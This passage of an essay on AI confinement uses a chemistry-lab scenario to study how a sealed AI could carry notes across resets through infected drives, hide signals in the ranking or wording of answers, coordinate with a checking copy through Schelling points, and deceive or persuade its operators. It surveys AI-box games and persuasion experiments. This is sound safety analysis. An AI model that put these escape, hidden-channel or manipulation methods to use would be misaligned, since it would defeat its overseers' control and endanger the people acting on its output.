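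The AI might also keep its notes outside the sealed machine. If March's stick infects the ordinary computer, and the operators use that computer to prepare April's question, the malware can copy the notes onto April's stick. The operators would then carry the notes back into the locked room, even if the reset had fully wiped the sealed machine. Agent.btz spread between drives and computers in much this way. Destroying every stick after one use doesn't prevent this, because the infected computer can copy the notes onto the next one. The operators can prevent it by reading answers on the second sealed computer and preparing questions on a machine that has never been connected to an outgoing stick.

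Even then, the AI can learn from the next question how its last answer went. "Seventeen of your 20 worked well, so suggest 20 more like them" reveals that the chemists trusted the list and which compounds they now favour. "Choose 20, but nothing containing chlorine" suggests that somebody objected to the chlorine. The operators needn't mention the old list. If the new data include test results for 20 compounds that had none in March, the AI can work out which ones the chemists made.

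A properly reset AI has no memory of writing the March list, but it may still be able to continue the plan. It can work out what an identical copy of itself would have recommended and compare that with the new data.

The laboratory could prevent this by asking the same question about the same kind of data every time and never giving the AI any results. The chemists would then get worse lists, because the results from the first 20 compounds are often the best guide to choosing the next 20.

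## How much an answer can carry, and how much harm

A laboratory that resets the AI, asks the same question every time and never reports any results still has to read the AI's list of 20 compounds. The obvious precaution is to keep answers short, because a hostile AI can fit less into a yes or no than into a page of advice. A simple proof shows that this can give considerable protection when the answer is a single yes or no, but almost none when it is a list of 20 compounds.

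### Counting the bits

Each extra bit doubles the number of answers an AI can choose between, so k bits can pick out one of 2^k answers. An answer chosen from N possibilities therefore carries at most log₂ N bits.

| Answer | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One compound from 1,000 | 1,000 | about 10 |
| 20 compounds from 1,000, in no order | about 3.4 × 10^41 | about 138 |
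| 20 compounds from 1,000, ranked | about 8.3 × 10^59 | about 199 |
| A page of English | about 10^900 | roughly 3,000 |

The figure for a page assumes 3,000 characters at about one bit of information each. Characters carry so little because English is predictable, and a reader who has seen "th" can often guess the "e". At that rate, the unordered list holds about as much information as a sentence of two dozen words.

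Ranking the 20 compounds adds 61 bits, enough to encode any 12-letter message for someone who knows the code. Chemists who plan to make all 20 don't need the ranking, so they can remove those 61 bits without losing anything they need by sorting the list alphabetically before anyone looks at it.

Other bits are easier to overlook. Many chemicals have several names, so an AI that can write either "acetone" or "propanone" has an extra bit to use, and the operators should make it refer to compounds by number. An AI that decides when to stop can also send a signal by its timing. If a run can last up to a week and the operators note to the second when it finished, they receive another 19 bits. They can avoid this by always waiting the full week.

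### The bound for short answers

Suppose the AI can give any of 2^k answers. For each answer a, let h(a) be the probability that harm follows if the operators receive a and act on it in their usual way. If they drew the answer at random instead, the probability of harm would be the average of these numbers:

q = (the sum of h(a) over all answers) ÷ 2^k

None of the h(a) is negative, so the largest can't exceed their sum, and the sum is 2^k × q. Therefore:

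probability of harm from the worst answer ≤ 2^k × q

This bound is attractive because it holds however clever the AI is. Even a superintelligence can do no worse than give the worst available answer.

If acting on a coin toss would lead to harm one time in a million, a hostile AI that answers a single yes-or-no question in place of the coin can raise the risk to two in a million at most. *A BOXED AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a far-fetched example in which one of the two answers leads, through a long chain of accidents, to burglars letting the AI out. Even an AI that foresaw this would only about double the chance of its release.

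To estimate q properly, the operators must assume they would trust the coin toss as much as the AI's answer it replaces. If the chemists would skip a safety test because of the AI's answer but not because of a coin toss, q has to include the risk of skipping the test.

The bound also weakens quickly as the operator asks more questions. As a participant in *A BOXED AI* put it, given a patient enough operator, "one bit at a time is unlimited bits". With the same q, ten yes-or-no questions raise the limit on the probability of harm to about one in a thousand, and 20 raise it past 100%, where it no longer rules anything out. For 100 questions, 2^100 is about 1.3 × 10^30, so the limit is about 10^24.

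This is the worst case, in which the AI can combine its 100 answers into one plan. If each answer could do harm only by itself, the risks would add up to at most 200 in a million, or one in 5,000. Much therefore depends on whether the AI can coordinate its answers. In *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, Häggström (2018) examined a design by the philosopher Toby Ord in which the AI answers only yes or no and the operators reset it after every answer. Häggström concluded that such an AI might in principle still smuggle out a dangerous message. It was unclear whether it could do so in practice, and this depended partly on how well it could hide that its answers were dishonest.

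Researchers who study leaks from computer systems have a closely related result. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) measures a leak as log₂ of the ratio between an adversary's expected gain after seeing a system's output and the expected gain before. If the adversary's chance of success rises from 1% to 8%, the system has leaked three bits. An older measure, the average number of bits leaked, suits a channel that people use many times but not an adversary who receives only one output, according to *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019). The same paper cites the "miracle" theorem, which implies that a system with 2^k possible outputs can't multiply an adversary's expected gain by more than 2^k, whatever the adversary is trying to gain. The limit is the same in the laboratory, although there the adversary writes the output instead of reading it.

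### One deadly compound

Suppose that one of the 1,000 compounds is deadly to handle and none of the chemists know it. A random list of 20 would include it 2% of the time. A hostile AI that recognised it would include it every time, which is 50 times as often. That increase uses log₂ 50, or about 5.6, of the 138 bits available to the AI.

More elaborate traps don't require many more bits. If three particular compounds were harmless separately but deadly together, about one random list in 146,000 would include all three. Deliberately putting them on the list takes about 17 bits.

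The chemists might try to protect themselves by shortening the AI's answer. They could shuffle the 1,000 compounds, divide them into 50 batches of 20, and let the AI choose between only a few of the batches.

| Batches offered to the AI | Bits in its answer | Chance that a hostile AI can choose the deadly compound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | 1 | 4% |
| 8 | 3 | 16% |
| 32 | 5 | 64% |
| 50 | 5.6 | 100% |
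| Any 20 compounds | 138 | 100% |

Cutting the answer from 138 bits to 5.6 does not protect the chemists against this danger, and it prevents an honest AI from picking the 20 best compounds. They get meaningful protection only when they offer a handful of batches, and at that point the AI does little better than chance.

A better way to use randomness is quantilization, which means choosing at random from the options that are good enough. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses this remedy and compares it to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but someone who searches the heap as hard as possible for an extreme apple may end up choosing only from bad ones.

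In the laboratory, the AI could name the 200 most promising compounds, and a simple program outside the machine could pick 20 of them at random and delete the rest. A hostile AI could still put the deadly compound among the 200, but the chemists would make it only 10% of the time. A choice of 200 compounds carries about 717 bits, five times as many as a choice of 20, but it is safer because the AI no longer controls which of its compounds the chemists make.

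The drawback is that the chemists make 20 typical members of the top 200, when an honest AI could have given them the top 20. They can get better compounds by asking for a shorter shortlist, but this raises the risk, to 20% with 100 names and back to 100% with 20. *Embedded Agency* warns that people will be tempted to keep adjusting such a setting, since performance seems to improve until something fails, perhaps suddenly.

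### Strategic confinement

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) makes a similar argument about secrets. It starts from Lampson's case of a service that could hide a customer's private data in the digits of its bill, and changes two things about that case.

The first change is that the customer can't work out the bill for herself. She can tell that the amount is roughly plausible but not that it is exactly right. She can guarantee only that the leak is at most the capacity of the hidden channel multiplied by the number of messages.

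The second change is that the service and its owner are both strategic, meaning each can reason about what the other will do. They also share general knowledge about the world, which gives them Schelling points, choices that stand out enough for two parties to settle on them without discussion. For example, two people who lose each other at a railway station might both go to the clock.

A customer's file may contain millions of bits, but the worst damage may depend on a single fact, such as whether she is likely to default on a loan. An ordinary program would be no more likely to leak that fact than any other part of the file, but a strategic service would choose it. If the fact is an obvious choice, the owner will know what the signal refers to, so the bill has to convey only a yes or a no. Schroeder de Witt concludes that limiting the number of leaked bits doesn't by itself limit the harm.

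He thinks such a limit does protect the customer if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver share too little to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact, which is the average number of bits needed to convey it.

The traditional approach of reducing capacity easily meets the third condition when an attacker needs the whole file, but the condition is very hard to meet when one fact is enough. A yes-or-no fact has an entropy of at most one bit. If only 2% of customers are likely to default, whether a given customer is one of them has an entropy of about 0.14 bits.

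Leaks of the same size can do different amounts of damage. Schroeder de Witt doesn't claim this as a discovery, but he argues that learnt agents can pick the most damaging use of whatever capacity is left, and that people who design confinement systems tend to assume they won't. In support, he cites experiments in which language models reliably settled on the same conventions in coordination games. He says the evidence that they can build secure hidden channels for themselves is preliminary.

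The argument doesn't transfer directly to the laboratory, because his receiver, the owner, is an accomplice who knows what the signal means and wants to exploit it. The chemists don't want to take part in a poisoning and don't share a secret code with the AI.

But the AI doesn't need a secret code, because by asking "which 20 should we make?", the operators have told it that they will make whatever it names. The chemists only have to read a name and order the ingredients, whereas an accomplice would have to work out what a signal means. The conclusion therefore holds for the laboratory, and for a simpler reason than Schroeder de Witt's.

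His second condition doesn't protect the chemists, because they can be poisoned without understanding anything. But unlike an accomplice, an unwitting receiver can take precautions. The chemists can draw lots, handle every compound as though it were deadly, or refuse to make one that worries them. These measures reduce the harm an answer causes without making the answer shorter.

The original argument applies more directly if the laboratory asks a second AI to check the list. A copy of the same model would have had the same training and might find the same choices obvious, so the two could coordinate without communicating beforehand. The order of the names could carry 61 bits between them, which is another reason for the operators to sort the list before the second AI sees it.

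### Schemes that rely on short answers

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers an oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", so each answer carries about 1.6 bits. The oracle would then need much longer to talk its operators into something. If it could also give probabilities to three significant figures, each answer would carry about 10 bits, but the operators might need to ask fewer questions. Neither limit would stop the oracle from steering people through the content of its answers.

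The same paper suggests that operators ask only questions they could eventually solve themselves, and check a random sample of the answers. A thousand checks would give a good estimate of how often the oracle is wrong. But they wouldn't reveal much about an oracle that lied only when it mattered. If it lied once in 10,000 answers, a random check of 1,000 would miss the lie nine times out of ten.

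Roman Yampolskiy, who later worked with Babcock on the six requirements for a container, proposed restricting the questions as well. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) sets out a protocol with graded limits on how a confined AI may communicate. Open-ended questions would give the AI room to manipulate people, so the operators would ask only "safe questions", which humans could answer without its help. Ideally, each question would have two possible answers, equally likely to be right, and a group of experts would review it beforehand.

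His example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. If the AI lies, humanity gets the cure three years late, which could also have happened if the scientist had tossed a coin.

The example is convincing, but its safety comes mostly from the scientist's plans, not from limiting the answer to one bit. The scientist is willing to try either cure first and will test whichever one the AI picks. If one of the "cures" were a slow poison that the tests couldn't detect, a one-bit answer would be enough to get it to patients first. Few of the questions that people most want to ask meet Yampolskiy's conditions, and operators who have had a run of good answers will be tempted to relax them. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy called long-term confinement unlikely and hoped to give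 researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, developed a more formal version, which they called the low-bandwidth oracle. They assume that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, that its overriding goal is release, and that at least one message it could write would lead to its release. An unrestricted oracle would therefore write such a message. The operators prevent this by limiting the oracle to a list L of permitted answers that includes no such message. Its best remaining option is then to choose the answer on L that earns the highest reward.

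To allow more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. This is plausible if the danger is persuasion, since a five-bit message is unlikely to persuade anyone to do much. It does not help with the deadly compound, because a single number between 1 and 1,000 is enough to identify it.

They give an example of how to reward such an oracle. Suppose L is a list of companies and the question is which company's shares will do best next week. If the oracle's choice comes in r-th place, it receives:

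R = (|L| − r) ÷ (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies. With five companies, the oracle gets 1 for naming the winner, 3/4 for the runner-up and 0 for the company that comes last. The operators have to be careful, however, because the oracle's answer may itself send investors to the company it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore prefer questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives one.

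The laboratory's question is better than the one about shares in this respect, because a compound's chemistry doesn't depend on who recommended it. But the chemists might be more enthusiastic about the compounds the AI recommended and put more work into them. They would also need something to compare its choices with. For choosing which research project to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random one, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does. The chemists could make ten of the AI's compounds and ten random ones, and hide from the staff which were which.

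Their other condition is that the reward must be episodic, meaning the oracle cares only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could split a plan across several answers, as with the March and June lists. Using several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half would come from a list of 32 safe messages, but nobody has established that all 1,024 combinations are safe. There is no problem if the operators can check the first half and settle the first oracle's reward before they ask for the second. If they can check only the complete answer, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message.

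### Vetting the options

All these schemes depend on every permitted answer being acceptable, no matter who or what chose it. The operators then don't have to know whether they are dealing with a wise adviser, a coin or an enemy. Short answers make this easier to check, because people can inspect two options much more thoroughly than 3.4 × 10^41.

The chemists could never inspect that many lists one at a time, but they could check the compounds on them. They would need to make sure that each of the 1,000 compounds is safe to make and store. They would also need to consider which compounds are dangerous together, and there are 499,500 possible pairs, without counting groups of three or more.

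Waiting for the AI's list and inspecting only those 20 compounds would take less work. If the tests are the same, the guarantee is the same, because the permitted answers are the lists that pass. But either way, the rule can exclude only what the tests detect. The fourteenth compound passes all the routine tests, so it would still be permitted.

When the operators can meet the rule, they need little trust in the AI. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) describes a game with a prize behind one of N doors. The player has one guess and an adviser who knows where the prize is but may want the player to lose. A random guess wins with probability 1/N, and a hostile adviser can only send the player to an empty door, so the advice is worth following whenever the chance that the adviser is friendly exceeds 1/N.

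Suppose all 1,000 compounds are safe and one would make a valuable drug. A random list of 20 finds it 2% of the time, so the chemists should follow the AI if they think it has more than a 2% chance of being friendly. Now suppose the deadly compound is back in the set, and a friendly AI would include the drug and leave out the poison, while a hostile one would do the reverse. If the poison would do as much harm as the drug would do good, the AI's list beats a random one only when the AI is more likely than not to be friendly. If the poison would do ten times as much harm, the chemists need to be at least 89% sure that the AI is friendly.

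## Whether written results can lead readers into harm

The calculations so far assume that the chemists receive 20 numbers, make 20 compounds and run the tests they always run. Real chemists also ask for reasons, and an AI that supplies reasons can influence which tests they run as well as which compounds they make. Suppose one chemist wants to keep samples of all 20 compounds in a warm storeroom for six months before anyone else handles them. In its report, the AI explains that the fourteenth compound shares a stable core with three approved drugs, so the wait would waste time. If the chemist agrees, the laboratory drops the only test that would have caught the poison.

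### Persuasion, deception and misinformation

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion as communication that shapes, reinforces or changes people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. That includes honest advice. Deception is communication chosen to make somebody believe something false. Misinformation is false information, whatever the reason for it. If the AI misjudges how stable a compound is, its report contains misinformation but no deception.

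An AI can also deceive without writing anything false. The fourteenth compound may really share its core with three approved drugs. But if the AI leaves out a fourth substance that has the same core and breaks down in heat, the chemist ends up with a false belief even though every sentence in the report is true.

None of this requires a conversation, although a conversation gives the AI more to work with.

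| What the operators receive | Honest mistakes | Deliberately bad choices | Arguments for those choices | Replies to objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 numbers | Possible | Possible | No room for them | No |
| A written report | Possible | Possible | Possible | Only to objections the AI predicted |
| A conversation | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

In a conversation, the AI can find out which objection worries the chemist, try another argument if the first one fails, and bargain. It can also put a threat or an offer in a report, but it can't negotiate the terms there. The laboratory's procedure gives the operators a list or at most a report, but most of the evidence about persuasion comes from conversations.

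### The AI-box games

The oldest evidence comes from Yudkowsky's role-playing games. In 2002, people on the mailing lists kept saying they would build an AI and keep it sealed until it convinced them it was friendly. They couldn't imagine anything it might say that would make them release it against their will. Yudkowsky wrote at the time that the games were meant to show they were wrong.

Two players meet in a private text chat, one as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, and talk for at least two hours. The AI wins if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets it out. Yudkowsky wrote down the full rules only after the second game:

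- The AI player may promise or threaten anything within the story, but can't offer real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, even by stepping out of character, but has to stay and talk.
- The gatekeeper decides alone, without consulting friends or a committee.
- If the gatekeeper tests one of the AI's inventions or inspects its code, the AI player decides what the gatekeeper finds.
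- Neither player reveals what they said, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky played the first game in March 2002 and promised to pay his opponent $10 if he failed to get out. In July he promised another opponent $20. He got out both times. People then began offering him thousands of dollars to try it on them, and he played three more games for higher stakes. He won the first of these, lost the next two, and stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

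Three games are too few to show that money makes the difference, but the gatekeeper who lost the first one suspected that it did. That gatekeeper had planned to ignore the stakes, out of curiosity about the methods, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anybody with a strong reason to win. After losing, the gatekeeper still supported AI boxing where it makes sense.

Another player, Justin Corwin, ran 26 trials. He set no time limit and approached his own subjects, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents had come to him. According to LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing*, both men got out in many games but not all. The page has no separate tally for Corwin, so it gives no success rate for the largest set of games.

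Later players had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage argued that getting out was much easier than most people assumed. Many people then challenged him, and he accepted the two highest bidders, who each paid $300 to play and would have owed $750 if he had won. He reported in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* that he lost both games, and he put his overall record at three wins and three losses. But he had faced only four gatekeepers, so he must have been the gatekeeper in the other two games and can have won at most two as the AI.

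Of the two gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage, one had given him a 2% chance of winning and the other less than 1%. Afterwards they thought he would beat an average person 80% or 90% of the time, and both said they had come close to losing. One said he might well have given in if he hadn't read Tuxedage's earlier posts about his methods. Tuxedage wondered whether his opponents were impressed only because they had paid to play.

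The AI player also won in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. The gatekeeper won in *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*, against an AI player who had prepared a new strategy, and in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, where the gatekeeper found the game uninteresting. Most players have kept their transcripts secret, though a few, including pinkgothic, have shared them.

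### How much the games prove

Yudkowsky called his own results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they do undermine the argument that a person who can't imagine being persuaded is therefore safe. One of Tuxedage's opponents also said, after winning, that his failure to think of an argument that would move him was a terrible way to estimate his chances.

The secrecy makes it hard to conclude much more. Yudkowsky defended it by saying that readers of a transcript would claim they wouldn't have fallen for the arguments. That worry is reasonable, but without transcripts nobody can tell whether the winning arguments would work for a real AI. For instance, a gatekeeper who fears AI might decide that losing the game would publicize the danger. Collusion seems less likely, since a player with willing accomplices had no need to lose two games in a row with thousands of dollars at stake.

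The players were also human. If a person can sometimes do this, a machine with better social skills could presumably do it more often, but the games can't show whether any particular machine has those skills. The gatekeepers were volunteers from a small circle of people who took superhuman AI seriously, so they may have been unusually open to arguments about it, or unusually well prepared for them.

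Players disagree about whether money makes the game more realistic. It gives the gatekeeper a reason to care about the outcome, as a real one would. But it also gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even when release would be best in the story, whereas a real gatekeeper who believed the AI could cure cancer would have a strong reason to release it.

*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* makes a good sceptical comparison with human prisoners. If Yudkowsky were in prison, he could hardly talk a guard into releasing him within a few hours, and intelligent prisoners seldom manage it. But guards face punishment for helping prisoners escape, and few prisoners can offer what a superhuman AI might.

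For the laboratory, the biggest limitation is that the rules count only voluntary release as a win for the AI player. An AI player who gets the gatekeeper to accept the blueprint for a dangerous machine hasn't won. The fourteenth compound is a dangerous output of the same kind, so a gatekeeper could accept the list, make the poison and still win the game.

### What experiments have measured

Since 2025, researchers have replaced the anecdotes with large controlled experiments. Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 people online and had 888 of them take a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with a persuader who was either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. Quiz takers earned more for correct answers, and human persuaders earned more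 when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for.

| Persuader argued for | Quiz takers who agreed with Claude | Quiz takers who agreed with a human |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 89% | 85% |
| The wrong answer | 46% | 35% |

Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about three percentage points when it argued for the truth and ten when it argued for a falsehood. The 46% overstates how many people Claude misled, because some would have picked the wrong answer anyway. But quiz takers whom Claude tried to deceive scored worse than those who worked alone. Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude did well because it expressed more conviction than the human persuaders.

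Claude's influence faded during the quiz, while the humans' didn't. In the newsletter *Import AI 414*, Clark quotes the researchers' suggestion that quiz takers gradually recognised patterns in Claude's messages. About half of Claude's arguments were for wrong answers, so the quiz takers had plenty of chances to notice that it was unreliable. The laboratory's chemists would get no such warning from an AI that gave good lists for eleven months and a bad one in the twelfth.

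The much larger study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, helps to distinguish the effect of reading a report from that of having a conversation. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue, usually for about nine minutes. Some participants instead read a 200-word message by a model and couldn't reply. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5.

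Going by those percentages, the conversations moved opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale, and the messages, which were less than a page long, moved them by about seven. Banning conversation would therefore have removed only about a third of the effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what made the models persuasive. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked 27% better than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. More elaborate psychological techniques, such as reframing an issue in moral terms, did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further gain of about 0.3 points. The changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A technical report full of plausible facts is therefore more worrying than a page of flattery, and chemists would probably find it easier to trust.

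These are changes in opinion, which matter here only if they affect what the chemists do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and behaviour. People who had talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition than people who had talked to an AI about something neutral. The effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, so a model that barely changes people's minds may still change what they do.

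*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (November 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict this. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how they split the prize. But the advisers were not trying to push participants towards a fixed goal, and giving away £97 costs more than signing a petition. Skipping a six-month storage test is closer to signing the petition, because it saves the chemists trouble.

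Hidden persuasion has worked poorly so far. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a two-month attempt to covertly change people's opinions of universal basic income. In a test on 1,406 people, a single open conversation about the subject shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, ten times as much as the covert attempt. This may be because participants in the long experiment seldom had a persuasive conversation. The laboratory's AI wouldn't have that problem, since the chemists will read its report carefully.

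### Readers who expect a trick

The participants in these studies were mostly members of the public, with little money at stake and no special reason to suspect sabotage. Quiz participants knew that the help "may or may not be helpful", but the rules forbade them to look anything up. None of the studies tested chemists who expect a hostile report, can check it against their own data and could poison somebody if they make a mistake. Such readers should be much harder to mislead, though nobody has measured the difference.

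Even some experiments with a hostile adviser hide its hostility from participants. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), participants used a sound chatbot for three cybersecurity tasks and an adversarial one for the next two, and learned about the swap only at the end. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests labels that flag manipulative tactics in a chatbot's messages, participants learned about the chatbot's hidden incentive after rating its advice. Unsuspecting users are the right people to study for consumer products, but the laboratory's operators know their AI might be hostile, which is why they sealed it in a locked room.

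The closest test of training is *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), in which people learned how language models work by playing the part of a model being trained. They were then less likely than others to give in to an AI's persuasion. The effect was in the same direction in all three scenarios, which included requests for a donation and for a payment, but it was clear only when the researchers combined the scenarios. Tuxedage's second opponent also credited his escape to knowing the methods in advance.

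Some AI systems, however, have beaten trained persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) extends the comparison from ordinary participants to experts. Readers who work with AI professionally can be swayed too. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer testing the company's LaMDA chatbot, became convinced that it was sentient. He made confidential material public and invited a lawyer to represent the chatbot, and Google dismissed him. He was one of many testers and had talked with LaMDA at length, but LaMDA was far weaker than today's models, and there is no sign that it was trying to recruit him.

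### Safeguards for the readers

Several safeguards don't depend on the readers being exceptionally strong-minded. The most popular is to use more readers. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion on a game publisher's forum, Byzantine Laser guessed that gatekeepers would fail much less often in groups, especially in groups of three or more. Yudkowsky listed a committee of gatekeepers as one of the variants that others might try.

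Whether using a group of readers works depends on how the group decides. Suppose three readers make their mistakes independently, and each accepts a sound argument for skipping the storage test 89% of the time and a false one 46% of the time, the same rates as the quiz takers who talked to Claude.

| Who can cancel the test | Chance of cancelling it after a sound argument | Chance of cancelling it after a false argument |
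|---|---|---|
| A single reader | 89% | 46% |
| Any two of the three | 97% | 44% |
| Only all three together | 70% | 10% |
| Any one of the three | over 99% | 84% |

A majority vote hardly helps, because each reader is wrong almost half the time. Requiring all three to agree before the test is cancelled helps a great deal, though the laboratory then runs more unnecessary tests. If any one reader can cancel it alone, the extra readers nearly double the risk. The same is true of anything a reader could do without the others, such as taking a copy of the AI home.

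Three chemists who trained together and read the same paragraph won't make independent mistakes. In the extreme case where a false argument that fools one always fools the others, every row in the last column returns to 46%. The laboratory can make its readers more independent by choosing people with different expertise and having each record a decision before they talk. It can also ask one of them to judge the compound from its structure and test data without seeing the AI's argument, so that any mistake that chemist makes can't come from the argument.

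A related idea is to separate the people who read the AI's output from the people who can act on it. Someone in the forum discussion noted that psychologists talk to prisoners all the time but aren't given the keys to the cells. Byzantine Laser suggested that people who have little or no contact with an AI should control its links to the outside world. In the laboratory, a safety officer who never reads the AI's reports could control the storage tests. A chemist who wanted to skip a test would have to persuade the officer without passing on the AI's text.

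Time also helps. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* said that his response to a real boxed AI would often be to think about it overnight and ask other smart people, which the game doesn't allow. In the political experiments, between 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. A month's delay might similarly weaken the report's effect on the chemists, provided they didn't reread it during that time.

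A fixed format removes the argument altogether. The AI could fill in a form with 20 compound numbers and a predicted shelf life for each, and a program could delete everything else. Limiting length helps more here than it did against the single deadly compound, because an argument takes more space than a compound's number. The AI can still enter a false shelf life, but the laboratory can test a figure of 900 days. A fixed format also prevents an honest AI from explaining its choices, and the chemists might have spotted a mistake in the explanation.

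The simplest safeguard is to set the tests before anyone reads the report. If a laboratory stores every compound for six months and no reader of the report can change that rule, a persuasive paragraph about stable cores can't get the test skipped. The gatekeepers who lost AI-box games had also decided in advance not to release the AI, but only their own resolve held them to it. For some kinds of result, nobody knows which tests to set, and disciplined readers can't make up for that.

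### Logs and explanations

Operators who distrust an AI's answer want to see how the AI reached it. They might read a log of its reasoning or use interpretability tools, which try to show what a model is computing by examining its internal numbers. Either method can expose poorly hidden sabotage, but it also gives people more to read. A week's log could run to thousands of pages when the answer was 20 numbers.

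If the AI can influence what goes into the log, the log is another report from the AI. A hostile AI could put the stable-core argument there, where it might be more convincing than in the answer, since people tend to believe what they think they overheard. Yudkowsky's rules allow for such tampering by letting the AI player decide what a gatekeeper sees when inspecting the AI's source code, on the assumption that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its own code and disguise its thoughts.

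Arguments are harder to hide in measurements of a model's internal activity than in sentences, but somebody still has to interpret the measurements and explain them to the chemists. An extra expert studying the AI can therefore increase the danger as well as the knowledge. The operators lose little by reading everything from a weak model, but if the model might outwit them, they should prefer checks that reveal a lot in a few characters.

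For the laboratory, that means running a program over the log instead of reading it. The program could report whether the AI ever considered how the fourteenth compound behaves in heat, or what percentage of its calculations another program could reproduce. If a person has to read the log itself, that person should have no say in which compounds the laboratory makes or which tests it runs.

### Keeping the AI ignorant of people

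All these precautions assume an AI that knows how to influence people. In 2019 Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued that developers should consider building AI systems without models of people. Part of their argument is that when people audit a design produced by an AI with a detailed model of what they approve of, their approval is weak evidence that the design is good, because the AI may have fitted it to their tastes. The audit is a more independent test if the AI knows nothing about those tastes.

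Evan Hubinger described a version of this called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to make sure it wasn't reasoning about anything else. The model might become very good at technical work but remain poor at manipulating its readers, since it would never have learned what they were like.

In 2022 a contributor to LessWrong went further and argued that careful choice of data makes boxing easy. First, the developers make the computer fully deterministic by removing its clock, network functions and sources of randomness, so that the AI can't learn about the world from the way the machine behaves. Then they give it only data that would be just as likely in a very different universe, such as one where octopus-like minds built the AI and atoms followed different laws. The game of Go meets this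 condition because its rules don't depend on physics or on who is playing. The contributor's argument leaves only the occasional random hardware error, which is pure noise that nobody can learn anything from.

Other contributors found gaps in both steps. A random error, such as a cosmic ray flipping one bit in the computer's memory, may change a result in a way that reveals a little about how the machine stores numbers. More importantly, the choice of problems reveals something about whoever chose them. For example, a set of engineering questions shows which technologies they have and which ones they want.

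The strongest objection is that few useful tasks meet the octopus condition. The chemical industry would be quite different if atoms followed other laws, and someone who wants a cure for cancer has to give the AI a lot of information about physics, chemistry and mammalian biology. A critic compared an ignorant AI with one that understood people, technology and the economy, and thought the ignorant one would be nearly useless. The original contributor, who had said that the sandbox would reduce performance little or not at all, conceded that this might be a serious problem. The critic's judgment seems too harsh for a laboratory that wants only a list of compounds, but producing that list does require facts about this world.

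An observant AI could infer a good deal from the laboratory's data. If they include results on human liver cells, it could infer that people will take the compounds. A temperature of 25°C in the stability tests suggests where the products will be stored. Gaps in the results suggest which tests the chemists find expensive. The list of tests shows which dangers the chemists look for, and so which ones they don't. Removing the staff's names from the files wouldn't prevent these inferences. It might not do much to prevent persuasion either, since in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, giving models information about the person they were talking to increased their persuasive effect by less than half a point on average.

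A model trained on human writing fails the condition before the operators load any data. Its training covered arguments, apologies, sales pitches and confidence tricks, and an air gap can't remove what it has learned. Every language model in the persuasion experiments was trained this way, as is any general-purpose chatbot the laboratory might install. Filtering the training text wouldn't be enough, because almost everything people write, including chemistry papers, contains some information about people.

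The laboratory could instead train a small model only on molecular structures and measurements. Such a model couldn't read the question "which 20 should we make?", so the chemists would have to turn it into a score for each compound, and they would lose whatever a general model had learned from the literature. But a model that had never seen text would be unlikely to persuade anyone to skip a storage test. If it somehow acquired hostile aims, it could still pick the fourteenth compound, because that requires only the knowledge of chemistry and of the tests that the chemists would have given it.

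## The argument that a useful box cannot be a safe one

Even a model that had never read a sentence could put the fourteenth compound on the list. The chemists would then make it, because they asked for a list in order to follow it. Several writers have built a general argument against boxing on this point:

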